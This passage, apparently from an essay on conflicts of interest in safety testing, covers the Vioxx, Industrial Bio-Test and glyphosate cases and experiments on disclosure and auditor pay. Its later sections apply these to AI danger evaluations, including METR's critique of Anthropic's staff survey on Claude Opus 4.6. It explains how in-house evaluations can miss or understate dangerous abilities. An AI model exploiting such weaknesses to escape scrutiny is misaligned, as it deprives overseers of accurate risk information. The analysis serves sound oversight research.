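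Two of the *BMJ* authors replied with a more serious allegation. They said that a week after the safety board asked for an analysis, Merck removed 21 diagnoses from the list of heart problems its experts would review, and backdated the change by almost three months. A company may have good scientific reasons for changing such a list, but they would not justify backdating the change.

### The people who were supposed to check Merck

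Weinblatt and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock, which he declared on a form three days before the cut-off date. Eight days after filling out the form, he agreed to advise Merck on Vioxx for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He denied having a conflict, saying the safety board had already finished its work. However, some patients were still taking their drugs when he signed the contract. Under Merck's own guidelines, board members were also not supposed to have investments large enough to call their independence into question.

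None of this establishes that money influenced Weinblatt, who insisted on an early analysis when Merck wanted to wait. But although he had disclosed his interests to Merck, they were not public at the time, so the disclosure did not help the doctors and patients who relied on the board.

Berman found that seven of the ten invited reviewers on the FDA's February 2001 advisory panel had interests in products of the companies under review. The agency announced most of these interests without saying what they were or how much they were worth. One of the seven, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, told the panel that the data suggested naproxen was at least partly protective. Six months later, he and two colleagues reanalysed the full VIGOR data, which the FDA had put on its website, and cast serious doubt on that protective effect. His disclosed interests would have misled anyone trying to predict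 his conclusions.

The journal also had a financial interest, because it sold 929,000 reprints of the VIGOR article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000. Berman argues that careful editors would have questioned the reversed comparison and asked for the number of heart attacks before accepting the article.

Merck earned more than $2.5 billion a year from Vioxx before withdrawing it in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the risk of heart attacks. An FDA report that year linked the drug to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths, whereas research in *The Lancet* estimated that it caused 88,000 heart attacks in the United States, 38,000 of them fatal. In 2007 Merck agreed, without admitting fault, to settle most of the lawsuits for $4.85 billion, which was less than two years' revenue from the drug.

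Merck's board also commissioned John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate. His report ran to more than 1,700 pages with its appendices and, according to Merck, found that senior managers had acted with integrity. FDAnews' *VIOXX REPORT CLEARS MERCK OF IGNORING RISKS, BUT SLAMS "POOR JUDGMENT"* reported that Martin's report also criticised "poor judgment and errors". One of Martin's partners told Claims Journal (2006) that nobody had directly asked the team about conflicts of interest with Merck. A lawyer unconnected with the litigation said that lawyers in Martin's position are "not paid to be impartial", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

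But suppose Martin was right. Witnesses told him that senior Merck scientists or their relatives took Vioxx until the day the company withdrew it, so those scientists presumably believed it was safe. The case would then be a stronger warning about conflicts of interest, because sincere and well-qualified scientists had kept finding reasons not to worry about a fivefold difference in heart attacks.

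Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA more power over drugs already on sale, including the power to order new studies and label changes. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* recounts that Congress also told the agency to build a system for finding side effects in healthcare records, which became the Sentinel Initiative. Voluntary reports from doctors are badly suited to a case like Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that such reports miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and notes that they are especially poor at detecting an increase in something as common as heart attacks.

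The FDA already knew about the heart attacks in 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002, so better data would not have been enough. Topol (2004) argued in *Failing the Public Health* that the agency could have ordered a trial of heart safety but never took the initiative. Bruce Psaty of the University of Washington worried that the agency might not use its new powers either, telling Knox (2007), "We'll see, if they get used." The FDA has since ordered many studies of drugs on the market, but companies have often finished them late.

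### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Naproxen was also involved in an earlier scandal. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, found records that did not make sense while checking a rat study of the drug. The study came from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois firm that tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for many manufacturers. It was one of the largest laboratories of its kind in the United States.

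Investigators found that staff at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories had invented results for tests they never carried out and had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. In one room, a faulty watering system drenched the cages, and so many animals died that technicians called the room "the Swamp". They used the abbreviation TBD for animals "too badly decomposed" to examine. Auditors later judged about 70% of the laboratory's studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

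Industrial Bio-Test made money by selling tests it had not properly done. Its clients got clean results they could use to win approval, but many had to pay for replacement studies. Monsanto, for example, had to repeat early tests of the weedkiller glyphosate. The laboratory depended on its clients for work, even though outside laboratories look more independent than a company's own scientists. Nobody had much chance of catching it until Gross looked at the raw data.

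The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978. The US Environmental Protection Agency followed with rules of its own, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted an international version in 1981. Under these rules, a laboratory must:

- write a protocol before the study begins and record any later change to it, with the reason;
- put one named scientist in charge of the whole study;
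- have people who are not involved in the study inspect the work and audit the report;
- keep the raw data and specimens so that government inspectors can compare them with the report.

These requirements directly address the failures at Industrial Bio-Test. For example, an inspector can ask to see a dead rat from a study. The internal auditors also provide some separation of roles, though they still work for the laboratory. The rules make fraud harder but cannot prevent it entirely. In the early 1990s, US prosecutors charged the owner and staff of Craven Laboratories, a Texas firm that had falsified tests for pesticide residues.

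Good Laboratory Practice does not require a study to be capable of finding harm. Suppose a chemical causes a tumour in one exposed animal in 100, and the tumour never occurs in unexposed animals. A study of 50 exposed animals has a 60% chance of finding no tumours. The laboratory could follow every rule, keep perfect records and accurately report that it found none. A study that follows every rule can also miss harm because it uses an insensitive strain of rat, as critics said of the industry's work on bisphenol A. Similarly, an AI developer could keep complete and accurate logs of a ten-run test that was too small to find harm reliably.

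Good records are still useful because they let regulators and others reanalyse the data and discover the weakness. But a certificate of Good Laboratory Practice shows only that the laboratory did what it said it did. Regulators must set the sensitivity of tests separately, through guidelines on matters such as the number of animals, and those guidelines can be out of date.

### The glyphosate review

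Readers may also be wrong about who wrote a report. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the first author listed on an article about another Vioxx trial later said the initial draft "was written at Merck" and then sent to him for editing. The published article omitted the deaths of some participants. A review of glyphosate in which Monsanto had a hidden part went uncorrected for much longer.

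*Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup* (Williams, Kroes and Munro, 2000) concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, posed no health risk to people at typical exposures. The three named authors worked at a medical college in New York, a Dutch university and a Canadian consultancy. The review became one of the most cited articles on the subject, and regulators in several countries referred to it.

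In 2017, lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made thousands of Monsanto's internal documents public. In one 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist proposed that the company write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that it had done the same with the 2000 review. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Monsanto's contribution amounted to authorship and says that the article's acknowledgements disclosed it. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their help but did not disclose that company staff had drafted any of the text.

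The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in a notice dated 28 November 2025, according to *Influential study on glyphosate safety retracted 25 years after publication* (2025). Most news reports appeared in December. The editor, Martin van den Berg, cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and accountability, as The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reported. He gave several grounds:

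- The authors based their conclusions about cancer only on unpublished Monsanto studies. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, from a group that campaigns against the company, quotes the notice as saying that they ignored "multiple other long-term chronic toxicity and carcinogenicity studies".
- It was unclear which parts Monsanto employees had written and how far the company had influenced the conclusions.
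- Monsanto may have paid the authors for the work without the article disclosing it, a point that Nestle (2026) also lists.

The notice added that the journal had received no response to its findings, according to California Insider.

Relying on Monsanto's studies was not necessarily improper, since a reviewer could argue in print that long studies done to official guidelines were better than the published alternatives. Concealing who made that choice is harder to defend, because readers thought three outside experts had weighed the evidence when the manufacturer may have done much of that work. Readers also could not check the judgment, because the studies were unpublished.

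The retraction does not establish that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while US and European regulators reached more reassuring conclusions. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and a large group of other toxicologists have asked the journal to reinstate the review. It is unclear how much the review influenced regulators, who had received the underlying studies directly from Monsanto. Scientists, journalists and juries did not have that access to the studies, so they had more reason to depend on the review.

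According to a critical commentary by Baur, Soskolne and Bero, *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, the company used other methods besides ghostwriting. They list using the least powerful statistical tests in research submitted to regulators, which raises the chance of missing a real effect, and challenging two members of a US government advisory panel, one of whom the government removed. If a company can influence who sits on a panel, moving the judgment outside the firm will achieve less than it appears to.

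The retraction did not come until 25 years after publication and eight years after the documents became public. Ordinary disclosure rules had not helped, because they relied on authors and sponsors to tell the truth about themselves, and it took a court to obtain the evidence that they had not.

### Who pays, who tests and who decides

After such scandals, governments kept companies paying for the tests but gave public bodies control over other parts of the process. For medicine, Brown instead recommends taking testing away from companies.

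| | Drugs in the United States | Industrial chemicals in the EU | Pesticides in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the tests | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sets the requirements | The FDA | EU law | EU law |
| When officials learn of a study | Before trials in people begin | Often only at registration, though firms must propose some animal tests first | Before the study begins, since 2021 |
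| What officials receive | Data on individual patients | Mainly summaries of studies | Full study reports and data |
| Who decides | The FDA | Firms may sell after registering unless the authorities intervene | The European Commission and member states, on scientific advice |

The FDA has the strongest position of these authorities because it can redo a company's analysis. Its reviewers Villalba and Li examined Merck's VIGOR data between June and December 2000, and the agency published the full results, which allowed Nissen and his colleagues to examine them too. This arrangement exposed the danger of Vioxx but did not lead to a prompt decision.

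A company can mislead even the FDA about a trial when the agency does not yet have the full data. In July 2001 Merck reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients taking Vioxx in one trial and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. This count covered only patients still on their assigned treatment. Another analysis put the risk of death on Vioxx at 2.99 times the risk on placebo (95% interval 1.55 to 5.77), but Merck did not give it to the FDA promptly. The trial also had no safety board. A regulator therefore needs early access to individual patient records and a rule about which analysis comes first, as well as the right to ask questions.

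REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information, with more required at higher tonnages. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, since missing evidence counts against the product. Under the older American law, officials often needed evidence of a risk before they could order tests for it. Checking under REACH is weak, however, because firms write the summaries themselves and the European Chemicals Agency examines only some of the registrations in detail.

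For pesticides and other products in the food chain, the EU has gone further. In 2017, more than a million Europeans signed an initiative to ban glyphosate that also called for changes in how the EU assesses pesticides. Partly in response, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. When a company commissions a study to support an application, both the company and the laboratory must notify the European Food Safety Authority before the study starts, so both would have to stay silent to hide an unwelcome result. If a company fails to notify a study, or notifies one and then leaves it out of the application without a good reason, it faces a delay of at least six months. The authority also publishes the studies, apart from confidential details, and asks outsiders whether they know of other evidence.

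A similar register would stop an AI developer from repeating a test and publishing only the most reassuring result. In the glyphosate case, the notification duty would not have revealed who wrote the 2000 article, because it was a review of existing studies, though publishing those studies would have let readers check its conclusions. The duty also covers only studies meant to support an application, and a company might say that an exploratory experiment had another purpose. Nobody knows how many studies companies used to hide, so it is difficult to measure how much the regulation has helped.

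### User fees

The FDA, a public assessor, gets much of its money from the companies it regulates. Since 1992, drug makers have paid a fee when they apply for approval, which is now more than $4 million for most new drugs. Fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the law.

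Critics say that this makes the regulator dependent on the people it is supposed to judge. The agency keeps its fee even when it rejects a drug, but it has a reason to keep the industry willing to renew the arrangement, and officials can avoid the embarrassment of a missed deadline by approving a drug. Suppose an agency starts by weighing errors as society does in the earlier example. If pressure over deadlines makes it count a false alarm as 2 units instead of 1, its threshold rises from 1% to 2/(2 + 99), or about 2%. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data, and they published corrected figures that also showed more problems among those drugs.

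Defenders of the fees reply that slow reviews also cause deaths. Before 1992 the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, and the fees paid for the staff who cut that time roughly in half. They can add that regulators may naturally be too cautious. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it would have saved them. Some pressure towards speed might therefore bring the FDA's threshold for approving drugs closer to society's.

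Defenders of regulatory fees are right that paying a regulator differs from paying a contractor such as Industrial Bio-Test. A company seeking to sell a drug in the United States cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, and a reviewer who rejects it does not lose a client. This removes the most direct financial reason to please the applicant, but reviewers still face deadlines.

The fees have more clearly affected how the FDA spends its time. Companies paid them to get faster approval, and until 2002 the law let the agency use them to review applications but not to monitor drugs already on sale. The office responsible for detecting Vioxx's side effects therefore received no fee money during most of the years the drug was on the market.

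## Experiments on disclosure, allegiance and auditor pay

Experiments come closer than case histories to showing what the same assessors would have concluded if someone else had paid them. Researchers randomly assign who has a conflict of interest, or who gets a remedy for it, and then compare people doing the same job. The most useful experiments involved students guessing the value of coins, forensic psychologists scoring offenders, and auditors inspecting Indian factories, so applying the results to AI developers requires some care.

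### Disclosure and the jars of coins

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The usual argument for disclosure assumes that people who know about an interest can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this assumption on about 150 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed how much money each jar held, and earned more for closer guesses. Others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

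The researchers paid one group of advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess. They paid the other two groups more if the estimator guessed high, and told the estimators about this in only one of them. These are the average results, to the nearest dollar:

| How the adviser earned money | Advice | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| From high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
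| From high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they didn't know about the adviser's interest. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses still rose. On average, the estimators earned less with disclosure and the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues explain the higher advice in two ways. One is moral licence, meaning that an adviser feels freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned, because the listener now seems responsible for the decision. The other is strategic, in that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the figure raises it beforehand.

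The listeners corrected in the right direction but not far enough, a mistake called insufficient discounting. Cain gives several reasons for it in his dissertation, which has the same title as the 2005 article. To discount correctly, listeners would need to know how strongly the particular adviser responds to money. They also tend to think of bias as deliberate lying, when much of it is unintentional, so they trust an adviser who seems sincere. And people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an experiment Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a date, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher sums tended to guess later dates.

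In later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined moral licence and strategic exaggeration separately and concluded that each can make advice more biased. They also found that listeners corrected for bias better when they saw biased advice alongside unbiased advice. If this holds for AI, a regulator who has both the developer's and an outsider's estimate of a model's danger will correct for the developer's bias better than one who has only the developer's estimate and a warning.

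The students had no professional reputation to protect, whereas an in-house evaluator may depend on the same readers for years. Those readers also already know who employs her, so a formal disclosure would tell them little. More importantly, the estimators learned what the adviser stood to gain but not how he or she had arrived at the figure. Readers who know how many of ten runs succeeded can recompute the risk, and the experiment did not test that kind of disclosure.

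### When disclosure helps

Later experiments added features of real markets. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI evaluators do not compete in that way, because the people who rely on a danger assessment seldom choose the evaluator.

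In experiments published in 2013, the psychologist Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosure could lower people's trust in an adviser and still make them more likely to follow the advice. Some felt that refusing would amount to calling the adviser corrupt, or would cost the adviser money. This pressure to comply eased when the disclosure came from a third party, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. An official who reads a developer's report alone is therefore probably under less pressure to accept its findings than one who hears them in a meeting with the staff who produced them.

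Disclosure can also improve advisers' behaviour. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often if they would have to disclose it. An evaluator could similarly sell her shares to avoid declaring them, though she would still work for the developer. In 2019 Sah reported that disclosure reduced bias in settings that reminded advisers of a professional duty to put the client first, such as medicine.

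Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply widely. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. An evaluator who has convinced herself of an optimistic reading of her results is not lying, so readers will see no sign of deception in her manner.

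### Doctors and industry-funded trials

Experts might use disclosures better than students do. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of clinical trials of three made-up drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder.

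The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after one of medium rigour (odds ratio 3.07, 95% interval 2.18 to 4.32). Naming a company as the funder reduced the odds by about a third compared with naming nobody (0.68, 0.49 to 0.94). If half the doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, this ratio implies that about 40% would when it named a company. Doctors also rated identical methods as less rigorous if a company had paid for the trial, and the effect of funding was about the same at every level of rigour.

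Kesselheim and his co-authors found this worrying and thought a trial's credibility should depend primarily on its methods, the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported. But one response, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), took the doctors' side, and Cochrane's conclusion that standard measures of quality cannot explain sponsorship bias gives them some support. Some extra doubt about a sponsored trial is therefore reasonable even when its methods look good. A penalty that does not shrink as trials improve is harder to defend, because a large trial with proper blinding leaves the sponsor less room to influence the result.

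The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so they may have paid more attention to funding than usual. Other experiments have not found the same reaction. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that statements about funding or conflicts of interest greatly affected general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant a trial seemed to Dutch psychiatrists. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or money from the companies, found the trial more credible, so readers' own interests may also affect their judgment.

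### Scientists who state their values

Elliott and Resnik wanted scientists to be open about their values as well as their funding. Elliott, McCright and colleagues tested how the public would react in *Values in environmental research* (2017). They recruited 494 American adults online and showed them the last slide of a talk on bisphenol A by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence. The slide's conclusion was either that the chemical harms people or that it does not. Some versions also said that Spence gave priority to economic growth, and others that he gave priority to public health. Participants then rated their trust in him on a seven-point scale.

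Stating either value reduced trust, by 0.89 points for economic growth and 0.46 for public health. Trust fell most, by 1.64 points, when people who favoured public health saw a pro-growth Spence conclude that the chemical was harmless. The same people also trusted a pro-health Spence, who shared their values, 0.92 points less if he concluded that the chemical was harmful, presumably because he seemed to have found what he wanted. Trust usually did not fall when his conclusion went against his stated values. In a second experiment, 482 other people read a policy recommendation by Spence. Stating a concern for growth again reduced trust, but stating a concern for public health had no clear effect overall.

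The groups within each experiment were small, and Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory. A 2021 replication of the first experiment, with 988 people, did not confirm that stating a value lowered Spence's rating. The rating fell by 0.12 points (95% interval from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04), compared with 0.52 in the original data analysed the same way. Spence's conclusion had a much larger effect. In both data sets, participants rated him about a point higher for finding harm than for finding none. In the replication, they also rated him about 0.6 points higher if he valued public health than if he valued growth.

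If people react to AI evaluators similarly, they will more readily believe an evaluator who professes concern for safety and reports danger than one who reports none, even if both run equally good tests. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, an experiment about a scientist who develops AI for medical diagnosis, recommends that scientists talk about their altruistic motives rather than their credentials or ambitions. This may win trust, but a developer could follow the advice without improving its tests. Spence also never said how much evidence he would need before calling the chemical harmful, so the experiments are of little use for predicting what would happen if an evaluator disclosed a 10% threshold.

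### Experts who think they work for one side

Court cases make it hard to study whether an interest changes the assessor's own judgment. Lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, so a favourable opinion may show only that the lawyer chose a sympathetic expert. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie used deception to avoid this problem.

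In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others to believe that the defence had. All the experts scored the same four offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the two sides' averages differed by as much as 0.85 standard deviations.

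With a gap of that size, about 66% of the prosecution's experts would rate the same offender high-risk, compared with 34% of the defence's. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the court treats any score above the midpoint between the two sides' averages as high-risk. The gap tended to be wider on the instrument that requires more judgment, which covers traits such as lack of remorse, than on the one that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

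The task closely resembles grading an unclear test of an AI model. The evidence is fixed, and a trained professional scores it using a guide that leaves room for interpretation, as it would for a transcript in which the model almost completes a dangerous task. Murrie's experts would not earn more for giving a particular score, and their connection with the supposed client was brief. An in-house evaluator may have worked for the developer for years and own part of it, which could make her allegiance stronger.

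Some differences work in the other direction. Experts in a lawsuit expect the other side to have its own expert, so leaning towards the client may feel like part of the job. The experiment also had no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The effect was an average, so some of the experts may not have been biased.

The experts were poor judges of their own bias. The researchers later sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, this did little to change their belief that they were objective. An evaluator's assurance that her employer does not influence her is therefore weak evidence, even if she means it. A developer could guard against bias better by hiding from graders which model produced each transcript and mixing in transcripts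 from older models. This would work less well if graders could recognise the new model by its style or ability.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on separation of roles took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw a firm's licence for false reporting.

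Few people trusted the audit results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors could expect to gain clients if they were known to be lenient and cheap and to lose them if they were accurate.

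The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 as they were. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
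- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

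### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting came from the readings for airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements showed only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the repeat measurements showed 59%.

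The repeat measurements did not bunch below the limit as the audit readings did. They would have if the bunching had either of two innocent causes: factories spending just enough on filters to comply, or the government setting the limit at a level that most of them could narrowly meet. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the audits did. Apparently some auditors wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring, even at factories where the true figure would have looked better.

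The next table covers particles first, then all pollutants together. The percentages for all pollutants are approximate because they come from adding up the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Particles between 75% and 100% of the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particles between 75% and 100% of the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% |
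| All pollutants within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The particle readings show that some auditors still misreported their figures, but the regulator now had a much better idea of which factories were breaking the law.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from attracting more honest auditors. The result also weakens the idea that honest reporting depends mainly on character, since the same firm might report honestly at one factory and fabricate readings at another.

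### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the control group account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

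The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because it was mainly the dirtiest factories that cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to worry than other offenders, since more honest assessment changes behaviour only as far as someone acts on the findings.

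The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might have found ways to collude with the people taking the repeat measurements.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

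The treatment group combined random assignment of assessors, central payment, repeat measurement and bonuses, so the experiment cannot establish how much each would have achieved alone. There were too few factories to test them separately. The study therefore does not prove that paying assessors from a central fund is enough.

The bonuses began only in the second year, so the timing gives some indication of their effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as factories cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started. Nothing similar happened under the old system. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that checking mattered too. Near the end of the experiment, auditors under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges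 had recently checked one of their factories.

The parts of the Gujarat reform also probably depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, central payment would not stop them from choosing lenient ones. A higher fee without checks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. An AI reform that copied only the cheapest part might do much less than the Gujarat results suggest.

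### Repeat measurement in AI evaluation

Assigning evaluators to AI developers at random and paying them from a shared fund would be administratively possible, regardless of who pays the evaluators now. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may suit fields in which an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. AI is probably one of those fields, since evaluators have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model. But longer assignments also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the developer's staff.

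The repeat measurement is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same technology and procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the factory. When the auditors' figures were repeatedly more favourable to the factory than the colleges', the auditor was the likely explanation. AI evaluators have no agreed method like this. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been biased or just worse at prompting.

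Chance would also cause disagreements. Suppose two honest teams each run the earlier test ten times on a dangerous model that succeeds in 20% of attempts. If a flag requires three successes, they will reach different verdicts 44% of the time. If they each run it fifty times and a flag requires four successes, they will disagree only about 1% of the time. The Gujarat researchers could average thousands of readings, so random errors largely cancelled out. An AI evaluator may assess only a few models a year, and a single discrepancy on a short test would be almost no evidence of dishonesty.

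Bonuses for agreement could make AI tests worse. An evaluator whose extra effort uncovered an ability that the checkers missed would lose the bonus even though she was right. If both teams expected to be paid for matching results, they could most safely earn the bonus by using the same standard prompts and stopping early. A payment scheme would need to reward an evaluator for finding a dangerous ability that others can reproduce once she has shown them how.

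Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to repeat. A second team can expose invented or selectively reported results by rerunning a fixed set of tasks on the same model version, with the same prompts and number of attempts. Outside graders can help detect the kind of allegiance that Murrie found by rescoring a random 20% of the transcripts without knowing the first score or which developer made the model. Neither check would reveal an ability that the original prompts failed to bring out. To look for that, the second team would have to be free to try its own methods, and its result would be a new test of the model more than a check on the first evaluator.

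## How AI developers have judged their own models against danger thresholds

A judgment based on the opinions of a company's own staff is harder to check than one based on tasks a second team can rerun or transcripts it can rescore. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinions when it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not take over the work of AI research. In August it reported on how much AI was speeding up that research, and the published version sounded more certain than the private one. METR reviewed both reports in detail.

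Both concern automated research and development (R&D). A model that could do an AI researcher's job might help build a more capable successor, which would do even more of the work. Dangerous abilities could then appear faster than developers could test for or guard against them.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had a capability threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Staff called this threshold ASL-4, after the company's AI Safety Levels. By then, models did too well on most of the relevant tests for the results to rule this ability out. SmarterX, a marketing blog, reports that Opus 4.6 sped up computer code 427-fold on one test, where a 300-fold speedup represented 40 hours of human work.

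Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines question by question. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 employee within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and it judged the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D to be very low.

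Survey designers choose between kinds of error, as evaluators do when they set a test's pass mark. METR assigned the ratings in the table. It called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and significant if it added meaningful uncertainty without overturning it.

| Choice | Error it makes more likely | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | A miss | Significant |
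| The title and headings pointed towards ruling ASL-4 out | A miss | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk | A miss | Minor |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | A miss | Significant |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding | A miss | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Either | Minor |

The lowest option on the form had the largest effect, because an employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace an L4 had to tick the same box as one who saw a 0.4% chance. Suppose eight of the 16 employees thought the chance was 40% and the other eight thought it was 5%. Anthropic could still report that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though their average estimate was 22.5%. By the rule given earlier, an evidence threshold of 50% makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Few people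 at Anthropic would defend that view, and Anthropic may have built it into the form without noticing. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

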